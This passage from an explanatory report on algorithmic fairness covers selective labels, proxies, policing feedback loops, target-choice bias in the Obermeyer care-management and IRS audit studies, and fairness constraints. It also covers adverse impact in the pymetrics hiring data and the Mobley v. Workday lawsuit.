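The bank doesn't know whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, which is an example of the selective labels problem. In the loan table from the first section, the bank approved 800 people in group A, of whom 80 defaulted, and 650 in group B, of whom 90 defaulted. Its records would show default rates of 10% and 14%, while the true rates among applicants were 20% and 30%. From the records alone, the true rate for group B could be anything from 9%, if everyone refused would have repaid, to 44%, if none would have. The bank can't calculate a false positive rate, since every false positive is someone it turned away.

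If a judge keeps a defendant in jail until trial, nobody finds out whether the defendant would have returned to court. Lenders likewise don't find out whether rejected applicants would have repaid. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research showing that tests on approved borrowers systematically misstate a lending model's accuracy and fairness for all applicants. Selection rates don't have this problem because they can be calculated without outcomes. For measures that require outcomes, *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) discusses training a second model to fill in the missing ones, then measuring disparity over everybody. The result depends on how well the second model, trained only on outcomes for accepted people, predicts outcomes for the rest.

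More records of approved loans won't help much, but the bank could approve a small random sample of the people it would normally refuse. About 60% of them would default. With the earlier figures of $300 earned on a repaid loan and $700 lost on a default, the bank would lose an average of $300 per loan, or $60,000 on 200 loans. A bank might well pay that to find out whom it has been turning away by mistake. A judge would find it much harder to justify releasing defendants at random.

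### Features that reveal the group

The verbs at Amazon were proxies, features that stand in for group membership even after a developer has deleted race or sex from the data. Researchers can look for proxies by training a second model to predict people's group from the remaining features. They usually score this model by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random member of the group above a random non-member, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) reports an AUC of 0.998 for predicting sex from chest X-rays and 0.69 for predicting race from the COMPAS data with race removed. *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology* (2026) reports average scores for predictions from tissue slides of 0.83 for sex, 0.73 for age group and 0.66 for self-reported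 race. Training on demographically balanced data lowered each of these averages by less than 0.02.

A high score shows that a model could identify the group, but not that it does so or that anyone is harmed as a result. The harm depends largely on the labels. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) reports an experiment on medical images in which researchers relabelled 25% of one group's sick patients as healthy. When a model could hardly tell the groups apart, it applied what it had learned from the correctly labelled group to both, and the damage was small. The more easily it could tell them apart, the more its accuracy fell for the mislabelled group.

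More data will not remove a proxy, and may help a model find subtler ones. Deleting proxies can work, but a postcode or a short time in a job may also help predict default, so a bank has to decide how much accuracy to give up.

### When predictions create the next records

Predictive policing software uses records of past crime to forecast where crime will occur. Police patrol those places, and the offences they find there enter the data for the next forecast, so a small error can grow into a large one.

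In a hypothetical city, two districts have equal crime, but the police have so far recorded 60 offences in the first and 40 in the second. Every day, one patrol goes to the district with more recorded offences and records one more. After the first day the count is 61 to 40, so the patrol returns to the first district the next day and every day after that. After 100 patrols the records stand at 160 and 40, and the first district appears to have four times as much crime as the second. Every record is true, but none of the 100 patrols went to the second district, so nothing could have corrected the impression.

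The result depends on how the police use the records. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) consider a gentler rule, which sends patrols in proportion to recorded crime. They model it as an urn with 60 red balls and 40 black ones. The colour of a ball drawn at random decides where the officer goes. The ball then returns to the urn, along with another of the same colour if the officer finds an offence. If crime is equal in the two areas, the long-run share of red balls is a random draw from a beta distribution set by the starting counts. Here that distribution has a mean of 60% and a standard deviation of about five points, so the original imbalance persists on average.

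A slight difference in crime between districts makes the imbalance in patrols worse. If an officer finds an offence on 10% of visits to one district and 11% of visits to the other, the second district's share of patrols eventually approaches 100%, although it has only 52% of the crime. Each visit there adds slightly more to the records on average, which brings more visits. Crimes that residents report enter the records without a patrol, which weakens the effect but does not remove it.

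Ensign and colleagues propose discarding some of the offences that patrols discover. If police go to one district 90% of the time, the analyst drops 90% of the offences they discover there and 10% of those they discover in the other district. In simulations with Oakland data, this brought patrols close to the right proportions on average. The method works only if patrols sometimes visit both districts, so it could not help in the first example. It also assumes that reported and discovered offences track the true amount of crime, and Ensign and colleagues accept that it might fail if they don't.

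Lum and Isaac tested an algorithm published by PredPol, a large American vendor of crime-forecasting software, on Oakland's records of drug crime. The algorithm used only the type, place and time of past crimes, but in a city where arrests are concentrated in non-white districts, place is a proxy for race. It would have directed police to Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was roughly equal in the two groups. Lum and Isaac then assumed that police would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them. As these extra offences entered the data, the forecasts concentrated increasingly on the places already targeted.

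PredPol replied in Mic's *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows* that it does not forecast drug crimes, because police can enforce drug laws selectively. PredPol thereby acknowledged the problem with the records, but its reply also means that the study did not test the product as sold. The Markup (2021) likewise notes that the study did not involve actual PredPol predictions. The study is good evidence of what such an algorithm does with such data, but much weaker evidence of what happened in any police force.

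### "Bias in, bias out"

The slogan "bias in, bias out" fits a model that learns to copy human decisions, like the program at St George's, and explains why training it on more of those decisions would not help. In other cases, the slogan can be wrong even about the direction of the bias. Suppose police search drivers from group B on weaker suspicion than drivers from group A, with these results.

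| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Searched | 100 | 400 |
| Found with contraband | 30 | 60 |
| Share of searched drivers with contraband | 30% | 15% |
| Share of all drivers, if unsearched drivers count as innocent | 3% | 6% |

A model that learns from the searched drivers to predict contraband will rate group B as the lower risk, because the police searched so many of its members for poor reasons. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2019) calls this effect, in which officers' bias against a group produces a model that favours it, bias reversal. The paper identifies two changes that restore the usual result: training the model to predict whom the police search, and assuming that everyone they did not search was carrying nothing. The argument requires the recorded outcomes to be correct, so it does not apply where the label itself is biased.

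The amount of bias in a model's output can differ greatly from the amount in its training data. A feedback loop can turn an initial chance difference into a large disparity, while a model that cannot tell two groups apart may largely recover from wrong labels in one of them. Predicting the effect of a flaw in the data therefore requires knowing what the model is predicting, whose outcomes are missing, and what happens to its predictions afterwards.

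### Which routes matter most

Ceccon and colleagues compared several of these routes by deliberately damaging datasets. They removed some or all of the disadvantaged group from the training data, or changed some of that group's positive labels to negative, then tested every model on undamaged data. The table shows the gap in true positive rates between groups, in percentage points, for four of their eight comparisons.

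| Data and groups | Undamaged | Group removed | 20% of positives relabelled | All positives relabelled | AUC for predicting group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, by sex | 1 | 6 | 9 | 48 | 0.998 |
| Census income, by sex | 8 | 21 | 21 | 55 | 0.93 |
| Employment, by race | 5 | 5 | 5 | 9 | 0.68 |
| COMPAS, by race | 17 | 16 | 21 | 15 | 0.69 |

For chest X-rays, mislabelling a fifth of the women with a disease did slightly more harm than leaving women out of the training data altogether. Mislabelling had a large effect only where the features predicted group membership, which is consistent with the experiment in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*. In the employment and COMPAS data, where the features are weak proxies for the group, wrong labels widened the gap much less.

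Ceccon and colleagues go further and suggest that, when labels are even mildly biased, it may be better to leave a group out of the training data than to include it. Six of their eight comparisons support this, but most of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs, so the claim seems unproven to us. The main result is stronger, although it comes from artificially damaging a few standard datasets with two groups each. Faces, accents and dialects may differ more between groups than these data do, and in that case Alloula and colleagues' results suggest that missing examples would matter more.

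Ceccon and colleagues warn against using their findings as an excuse to neglect inclusion. They recommend saving scarce, carefully checked data on disadvantaged groups for testing, since a test drawn from the same faulty records as the training data can hide the fault. They also advise developers to compare several possible labels before choosing what the model should predict.

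## How bias enters through the objective

A model's training objective consists of a target, or label, and a rule for adding up the model's errors. Somebody has to choose both, and if either is wrong for the purpose, accurate records won't correct the problem.

*Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (2023) describes how researchers used pneumonia patients' deaths to train models that would help doctors decide whom to admit to hospital. One algorithm learned that asthma lowers the risk of dying. This pattern in the data was real, because doctors had often sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where aggressive treatment saved them. But to decide whom to admit, doctors needed to know who would be likely to die if everyone got the same care. A hospital that relied on the model might have sent patients with asthma home.

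### Predicting cost instead of illness

Many American health systems run "high-risk care management" programs, which give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so a model helps to choose who gets them. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one of the most widely used in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*. They had access to its inputs, its scores and the patients' later outcomes.

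The model used one year of a patient's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and costs but not race, to predict the patient's total medical costs the next year. The hospital in the study automatically put patients forward for the program if they were above the 97th percentile of risk, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. Obermeyer and colleagues studied 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients between 2013 and 2015, comparing how ill those with the same score turned out to be.

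At the 97th percentile of the risk score, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and white patients 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. Diagnosis counts may understate illness in people who see doctors less often, but laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, hypertension, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

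As a forecast of costs, the model did well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 a year less, even though everyone in the study had insurance. The researchers suggest several reasons, among them transport, jobs and child care that make appointments harder to keep, distrust of the health system, and the way doctors treat Black patients. Whatever the mix, a model that predicts costs accurately has to underestimate how ill Black patients are. Its scores were calibrated by race for cost and badly miscalibrated for health. (People who worry about advanced AI pursuing the wrong goals describe a similar gap between what designers measure and what they want.)

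To estimate the effect on enrolment, the researchers ran a simulation that replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those automatically put forward rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This is the study's best-known result, but it is an ideal, because the swaps relied on health outcomes that no model could have known in advance. The researchers also trained three new models on similar inputs but with different targets, which is closer to what a developer could do. The table describes the 3% of patients each model ranked highest.

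| Target | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the target from costs to health conditions nearly doubles the share of Black patients among those the model selects. The selected patients also have more illness and lower spending, so whether the change makes the model worse depends on what the program is for. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that cost was a reasonable choice, since saving money was part of the aim and sicker people tend to cost more. But they point out that these programs mostly work by preventing medical crises and don't reduce every kind of cost.

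Doctors corrected very little of this. The patients who enrolled were 19.2% Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked people at random from those with similar scores. Picking the people with the worst predicted health at each score would have made the group 26.9% Black.

When the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. By one measure, Black patients in its data had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. A new target that combined predicted health with predicted cost cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758, without changing the inputs or the training method. The article describes plans to build on this in a later version of the product.

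### Care-management tools since 2019

In October 2019, New York's health and financial regulators wrote to UnitedHealth Group, the company behind the tool, which is called Impact Pro. They told the company to show that the tool was not discriminatory or stop using it, Government Technology reported. The company defended the tool, according to the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019).

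Models that predict cost are still in use, and some get even the costs wrong. *Prediction of non emergent acute care utilization and cost* tested a standard model, CDPS, on 2.6 million people in six states who were on Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes. CDPS underestimated costs for Black patients and overestimated them for white patients, with differences of $11 to $46 per person per month. A better model narrowed these to between $5 and $25, but the Impact Pro case shows that even a perfect forecast of costs could underestimate how sick patients are.

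Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025) found in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* that 71% of American hospitals in a government-funded survey used predictive models in 2024. Of those, 74% said they had tested at least some of their models for bias, and 57% said they had tested all or most. These figures don't show which standard the hospitals used in their tests. A hospital that checked Impact Pro's scores against costs, the outcome it was built to predict, would have found almost nothing wrong.

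Federal rules have a similar gap. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools* forbids health providers to discriminate through such tools, but the duty to identify risky ones covers only tools with inputs that measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability. A model that used only past bills would fall outside that duty and could still make the same mistake.

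### Choosing whom to audit

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) does not know taxpayers' race when it chooses which returns to audit. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) studied 148 million returns for 2014 and the 780,000 audits that followed. They had no record of race either, so they used first name, surname and neighbourhood to estimate the probability that each taxpayer was Black.

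They then calculated the gap in audit rates in two ways. The first splits each return between the groups, so a taxpayer with a 70% chance of being Black counts as 0.7 of a Black taxpayer and 0.3 of a non-Black one. This gave audit rates of 1.24% for Black taxpayers and 0.43% for others, a gap of 0.81 percentage points. The second fits a straight line to audit rates as the estimated chance rises from 0 to 1, and gave a gap of 1.34 points. The first method should underestimate the gap, because Black taxpayers face more audits than others with the same estimated chance of being Black. The second should overestimate it, because names and neighbourhoods also carry information about things like income, which themselves affect audits. Voter records from North Carolina, which gave the self-reported race of about 2.5 million taxpayers, supported both expectations. The true gap therefore probably lies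 between the two figures, so the IRS probably audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else.

Most of the gap arises among people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a payment to workers on low and middle incomes. Black taxpayers are more likely to claim it, and the IRS audits claimants more often, but that explains only about a fifth of the disparity. Black claimants were still 2.9 to 4.4 times as likely to face an audit as non-Black claimants. Their audit rates were higher even when compared with non-Black claimants who had underreported their taxes by similar amounts.

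The most likely explanation is the program's target. About three-quarters of audited EITC returns came through an automated program designed to find overclaimed refundable credits, which the government pays even to people who owe no tax. Elzayn and colleagues simulated different targets using data from nearly 72,000 audits of randomly selected taxpayers, which avoid the selective labels problem. Models designed to find overclaimed credits selected Black claimants more often than others, while models designed to find the largest total of underreported tax from any source selected them less often.

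Each target selects for a different kind of error. The claimants who underreport most are disproportionately non-Black and tend to have business income, hiding so much of it that they appear to qualify for the credit. Only part of what they owe is overclaimed credit. Returns from Black claimants more often appear to break the rules on which children a taxpayer may claim, and those mistakes affect almost nothing but the credit. The choice of target explains only part of the actual disparity, which was larger than differences in overclaiming would imply. The researchers suspect that the available features, such as records of child custody, predict less well for some groups than for others.

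The IRS had reasons for its target. By some estimates, about a quarter of EITC payments are improper, and checking a claimed child by post is much cheaper than investigating a business. Audits for total underreporting would each cost more but would find more unpaid tax. The disparity may be an unwelcome result of a defensible policy if the purpose is to police credits, but if the IRS means to collect what people owe, it chose the wrong target, and poorer families suffered for it. About two-thirds of EITC audits begin before the refund goes out, so a family can wait months for money it is entitled to.

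In May 2023, after an early version of the study appeared, IRS commissioner Daniel Werfel wrote to the chairman of the Senate Finance Committee that the agency's initial findings supported the study's. In September he said the agency would substantially reduce the number of postal audits focused on the EITC and similar credits. Fewer audits would shrink the percentage-point gap between the groups' audit rates, but the ratio of those rates could stay the same unless the IRS also changed how it selected returns.

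### Small groups in an average

An objective that adds up errors over everybody can favour the larger group even when the target is right, as it did among the bank's borrowers. Suppose an employer tests 900 people from group A and 100 from group B, and scores in each group are spread evenly from 0 to 100. Everyone who scores above 60 in group A can do the job, but in group B everyone above 50 can, perhaps because the test is in their second language. The employer knows exactly who is qualified and wants the single cut-off that results in the fewest mistakes.

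| Cut-off | Unqualified people accepted from A | Qualified people rejected from B | Total errors | Share of B's qualified people rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 90 | 0 | 90 | 0% |
| 55 | 45 | 5 | 50 | 10% |
| 60 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 20% |

Each one-point rise in the cut-off prevents nine mistakes in group A and causes one in group B. The cut-off with the fewest total errors is therefore 60, which gives an accuracy of 99%. At that cut-off, every qualified person in group A passes, but one in five qualified people in group B fails. With real, noisier data, the best cut-off would be close to 60 rather than exactly 60.

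If the groups had 500 members each, moving the cut-off by one point between 50 and 60 would prevent five mistakes and cause five. Every cut-off in that range would therefore make 50 errors, but a cut-off of 50 would reject no qualified people from B, while a cut-off of 60 would reject 50. So equally accurate models can have very different disparities, and an employer who compares them only on accuracy has no reason to pick the fairer one. *Multi-Target Multiplicity* (2023), which revisits the care-management case, adds that the choice is harder when the target is also uncertain, because a model may have a high false positive rate for one plausible target and a low one for another.

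### How models exaggerate a pattern

A model that minimises errors can also produce a larger disparity than the one in its data, which researchers call bias amplification. Suppose a model has to predict whether people in photographs are cooking, and that 60% of the women and 40% of the men are. If the photographs are so blurred that the model can distinguish women from men but not what anyone is doing, it will make the fewest mistakes by predicting "cooking" for every woman and "not cooking" for every man. It will be right 60% of the time, compared with 52% if it guessed in the same proportions as the data. But this widens the gap between women and men from 20 percentage points in the photographs to 100 in the predictions.

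Experiments broadly fit this account. *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (2022) trained image classifiers on data with artificial biases of known size, and found that amplification occurred mainly when a person's group was easier to recognise than what the model had to predict. Amplification also varied with the model's size and confidence, the amount of training data, and the stage of training. *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* (Leino, Black and colleagues, 2018) identified another cause. When data are scarce, the usual training method gives too much weight to features that are only moderately informative. If many of these features point towards the same answer, the model will give that answer too often. Removing some of these features reduced the bias without harming accuracy.

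*Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (2024) points out that preventing amplification only reduces a model's disparity to the level in its training data. A lender whose past decisions were prejudiced could eliminate amplification and still have a prejudiced model.

### Writing fairness into the objective

Since the objective causes some of these problems, a natural response is to change it. Let θ stand for the model's weights, L(θ) for its average loss over the training records, and TPR for the true positive rate, in the hiring example the share of qualified people who pass. The developer then solves a constrained problem:

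minimise L(θ) subject to |TPR_A(θ) − TPR_B(θ)| ≤ ε

The number ε is the largest gap the developer will accept. In practice, many developers minimise L(θ) + λ × |TPR_A(θ) − TPR_B(θ)| instead, where a larger λ penalises the gap more. In the hiring table, with total errors as the loss, the unconstrained cut-off is 60 and the gap is 20 percentage points. If ε is 10 points, the cut-off has to fall to 55, and total errors rise from 10 to 50. If ε is zero, the cut-off falls to 50 and there are 90 errors.

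The loss is that large only because both groups share a cut-off. With a cut-off of 60 for A and 50 for B, the employer would make no mistakes. But using two cut-offs would be disparate treatment, and American law forbids employers from using different test cut-offs by race or sex.

A developer also needs to know who belongs to which group, at least during training. The IRS doesn't record race, so it could not apply such a constraint without estimates like those of Elzayn and colleagues. Leaving out group membership can also do harm. In *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, a risk score that left out race underestimated the risk for Black participants, whose family medical histories were less complete. Black participants made up 66.1% of the higher-risk half under that score, and 74.4% when the score included race.

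The constraint enforces only the standard the developer wrote down. False positive rates can still differ when true positive rates are equal, and the impossibility theorems rule out meeting every fairness standard at once. A gap that is small in one population may also be larger in another. Suppose the employer uses the cut-off of 55 in a second town, where 30 of the 50 qualified people in group B score between 50 and 60. About 15 of them would fail, and the gap would be 30 points instead of 10. In one real case, a hiring vendor's debiased models still showed adverse impact in use.

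Making the better-served group worse off can also satisfy a constraint on the gap between groups. The employer could equalize the true positive rates by raising group A's cut-off to 68 and leaving group B's at 60, so that one in five qualified people failed in each group. Another 72 qualified people in group A would miss out on a job, and nobody in group B would gain one. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023), by Mittelstadt and colleagues, calls this "levelling down" and finds that many current fairness measures lead to it.

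Training would not make the model worse for group A if it could easily improve results for group B instead, but sometimes it can't. If one group's medical scans are poorer and the model does worse on them at every threshold, the only useful way to equalise both error rates is to make the model worse for the other group. More people's tumours would then go unnoticed. Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that researchers rarely do the analysis needed to justify such a result, and that they should look at the harm people suffer as well as the gap between groups. A minimum standard avoids the problem, because making the model worse for group A would never help to meet it. The employer could, for example, require that at least 90% of qualified people in every group pass.

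People disagree about how much accuracy a model must lose to be fair. On the training records, adding a fairness constraint can never reduce the lowest achievable loss, since any model that satisfies the constraint was already available without it. Leino and colleagues accept that some bias cannot be removed without losing accuracy, but in some of their experiments removing bias made the model slightly more accurate. This is possible because developers don't always start from the best possible model.

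A stronger objection is that the loss measures agreement with the records, which may be wrong. In the earlier hiring example, managers wrongly marked 30% of group B's suitable applicants as unsuitable. If 60% of a set of applicants are suitable in both groups, the records show 60% for A but 42% for B. A model that accepts anyone more likely than not to be suitable will accept the A applicants in this set and reject the B applicants. If a constraint makes it accept both groups, its measured accuracy on the B applicants falls from 58% to 42%, while its true accuracy rises from 40% to 60%. *Recovering from Biased Data* proves that, under certain assumptions, training with a constraint on true positive rates recovers the best model.

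Correcting for bias is likely to make a model less accurate when the labels are sound and the model is already close to the best available. When the labels are suspect, a drop in measured accuracy may mean the correction is working, and only a test on more trustworthy labels can show whether it is. Accuracy also depends on which outcome is measured. Of the three care-management models, the one trained on chronic conditions was the worst at finding patients with high medical costs and the best at finding sick ones.

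## Disparities measured in hiring and public benefits

Researchers use correspondence studies to test whether employers treat Black and white applicants differently. They send out equally strong made-up résumés under different names and count the replies. The largest such study sent about 83,000 applications to 108 big American companies between 2019 and 2021. It found discrimination against distinctively Black names in 7% of positions, according to *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026). This is good evidence about the effect of a name, because little besides the name differs. But the researchers learn only whether somebody called back, so they can't tell whether a recruiter or a program rejected the applicant.

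Researchers with access to a vendor's model can test how it responds to inputs they choose, but real applicants may differ from the test data, and employers may use the scores in ways nobody tested. Records of real decisions avoid both problems, but real applicants also differ in their qualifications, so a gap in outcomes may have causes other than bias. Employers and vendors own these records and rarely share them.

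### The four-fifths rule

American regulators compare groups by their impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. Under the four-fifths rule, they treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of adverse impact, their term for disparate impact. The invented bank approved 65% of applicants from group B and 80% from group A, a ratio of 0.81. The bank would pass if the rule covered lending, even though it refuses reliable applicants from group B twice as often as those from group A.

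When few people apply, a low ratio may be luck, so regulators also look for a statistically significant difference. The usual test calculates

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

where s₁ and s₂ are the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and p is the share selected from both groups together. If the groups really had the same chance, a z of 1.96 or more in either direction would turn up about one time in twenty. An employer who selects 70 of 100 applicants from one group and 50 of 100 from another has an impact ratio of 0.71 and a z of 2.9. With 7 of 10 and 5 of 10 the ratio is the same, but z is only 0.9, which is weak evidence of anything.

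Failing the rule gives regulators a reason to investigate, but does not by itself show that an employer has broken the law.

### Four million applications through one vendor

Bommasani and colleagues obtained the records of pymetrics, which screened job applicants with online games that measured traits such as processing speed, trust and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in a role from random people in its database. The model therefore favored applicants whose play resembled that of existing staff, and it recommended anyone who scored above 0.5. Employers received an average of 2,404 applications per position, so an applicant without a recommendation was unlikely to get any further.

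The data cover 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. Under the agreement, pymetrics could ask the researchers to remove confidential business information but could not veto their findings.

| Group | Recommended, all positions pooled | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact | Share of the group's applications sent to those positions |
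|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 47 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 82 (10.6%) | 25.9% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 748 | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
| White | 58.3% | 877 | 4 (0.5%) | 0.8% |

When all positions are pooled, the impact ratio for Black applicants is 52.5/58.3, or 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule. Researchers at pymetrics had reached the same conclusion earlier. But the federal guidelines apply the rule to each job, so Bommasani and colleagues tested positions separately wherever at least 30 members of a group had reported their race. About one in ten positions then showed adverse impact on Black applicants, and 30.7% of Black applicants had applied to at least one of these positions. If the models had recommended Black and Asian applicants to the affected positions at the most-selected group's rate, another 11,513 applications from Black applicants and 29,320 from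 Asian applicants would have gone forward.

Testing hundreds of positions will produce some false alarms, so the researchers used a standard correction, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which keeps the expected share of false alarms among the flagged positions to 5% or less. Without it, they would have counted 136 positions with adverse impact on Black applicants instead of 82. The significance test only checks whether two rates differ at all, so a position with a true ratio of 0.85 could pass it and have a measured ratio below 0.8 by chance. This probably doesn't explain much of the result, because the same procedure flagged only six positions for adverse impact on Hispanic applicants, though nearly as many of them reported their race as Black applicants did.

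The disparity varied by occupation. After the correction, about 17% of computing and mathematical positions showed adverse impact on Black applicants, compared with 3% of sales positions. Few positions showed adverse impact by sex alone (17 on women and one on men). However, 44% of Black women's applications went to positions that had an adverse impact on them relative to the most-selected combination of race and sex.

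### How pooling hides a disparity

Suppose a vendor screens applicants for two jobs, and 100 Black and 100 white people apply for each.

| | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 70 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.71 for white applicants |
| Job 2 | 30 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.60 for Black applicants |
| Both jobs pooled | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 1.00 |

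Each job fails the four-fifths rule, and the difference is significant (z = 2.9 for both), but the pooled selection rates are identical. A Black applicant for job 2 gains nothing from the vendor favoring Black applicants for job 1.

Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), a summary by the same researchers, gives a similar example of disparities cancelling out. In the pymetrics data, only four positions had an adverse impact on white applicants, so there was little to cancel. It seems more likely that the many positions with small gaps diluted the large gaps at the others.

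The choice between pooled and separate tests also matters to regulators. New York City requires employers who use automated hiring tools to get an independent bias audit every year. Bommasani and colleagues point out that the city's worked example for vendors appears to merge data from different positions and even different employers. A vendor with results like those of pymetrics could pass such an audit.

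### What the pymetrics data leave open

Pymetrics aimed to remove adverse impact from every model, and outside researchers who inspected seven models in a study it funded found that training did include a constraint for this purpose. The records still show adverse impact when the models were used. They don't show why, but applicants may have played the games differently from the people whose data pymetrics had used to build and check the models.

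Only 40% of applicants reported their race. Bommasani and colleagues think the missing data make their totals too low, because some affected applicants go uncounted and some positions have too few known members of a group to test. They are right about the totals, but people who report their race may differ from those who don't, so the true ratio at any one position could be higher or lower. Only 16% of applicants said they lived in the United States, and London was the most common city, so many of these positions may fall outside the American rule that the study applies.

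The largest gap in the evidence is that the researchers had no data on how well anyone did the job, so they could not test whether the game scores predicted performance, or whether a fairer model would have served employers equally well. An employer might be able to justify some of the disparity if playing like the current staff predicts good work, but if it doesn't, thousands of people missed out for no good reason. The study is strong evidence of a disparity in deployed systems, but it does not show how much of that disparity was bias by a legal or moral standard. The data also end in 2022, before recruiters could use today's language models to read résumés, and other vendors' tools may behave differently.

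### People rejected everywhere

Bommasani and colleagues studied whether applicants are more likely to be rejected repeatedly when employers share a vendor, using data from 156 employers that did. Most people in the data applied only once, but more than 500,000 applied at least twice. Of those who applied to four positions, 10% were not recommended for any of them, which the researchers call systemic rejection. The models turned down 42% of applications overall, so if each decision were independent, roughly 3% of people (0.42 to the fourth power) would be rejected all four times. The observed rate of systemic rejection was also significantly above the paper's own baseline, which uses each position's actual selection rate.

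Reused game results and shared models explain part of the pattern. The company kept each person's results for 330 days and reused them, so one poor performance could affect applications to several employers. Some employers also shared models, 42 in all, and an applicant to two companies with the same model would get the same score from both. But few people applied to two such companies, so most of the pattern must come from different models that rewarded similar play.

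Real applicants differ in ability, so a weak candidate would be rejected more often than chance predicts even if every employer decided alone. The paper addresses this objection by reanalysing the 83,000 fake applications, where rejections closely matched the independent baseline. This only partly answers the objection, because the résumés in that study were deliberately made equally appealing, which left little reason for the same candidates to keep failing. The excess is real, but nobody yet knows how much of it the shared vendor caused. The paper acknowledges that the lack of data on applicants' quality affects this finding, though not the one about race.

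To simulate how applicants might avoid being rejected everywhere, the researchers asked pymetrics to score 1,000 randomly chosen applicants with 495 of its models, and got results for 939 of them. All 939 were recommended by at least 52 models, but nobody applies for 495 jobs. When the researchers drew jobs only from those that similar applicants had applied for, a person needed 25 applications to bring the risk of rejection everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. Among the 522 people who actually applied exactly ten times, 4% were rejected everywhere, which is only about 20 people. These rates don't settle whether being rejected everywhere is a distinct moral wrong.

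### Mobley v. Workday

The main American court case about such tools concerns Workday, whose software more than 11,500 organisations use. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using Workday's AI tools and got none of them, according to Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). He also says some rejections arrived within hours. Mobley argues that Workday is liable as the employers' agent, and the court let his claims proceed in July 2024, as Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) explains. The judge, Rita Lin, rejected the claim that Workday intended to discriminate, so the case depends largely on disparate impact.

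In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed older applicants to bring their age claims together, and more than 15,000 have joined. In June 2026 she ruled that California's discrimination law could cover applicants in other states, because Workday allegedly acted from its headquarters there. She also let the plaintiffs pursue a claim that the software uses gaps in employment history as a proxy for disability, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). Workday says the claims are false, its tools consider only qualifications, and its customers make the decisions.

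The plaintiffs asked in September 2026 to represent much larger groups of applicants. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes the company's reply of 10 November. Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI features scored most of the 15,000, and that the plaintiffs' expert could not analyse age because the data did not include it. It also says the plaintiffs report the same rejections and silence from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. The first two points are serious if correct, but the third proves little. People join such a lawsuit after employers reject them, so their accounts will contain mostly rejections whatever the software did. A hearing is due on 9 March 2027, and no court has yet decided whether the tools discriminate.

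A case like this needs the sort of records that pymetrics gave to researchers, and rejected applicants don't have them.

### The federal retreat from disparate impact

American courts have recognised disparate impact in employment since *Griggs v. Duke Power* in 1971. The company required a high-school education or a pass in a general intelligence test for certain jobs. Both requirements disproportionately excluded Black workers, and neither was closely related to the work. The Supreme Court ruled that the requirements were unlawful even without discriminatory intent. Congress wrote a version of this rule into the Civil Rights Act in 1991. A worker must show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer does so, the worker can still win by showing that the employer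 refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative that does less harm.

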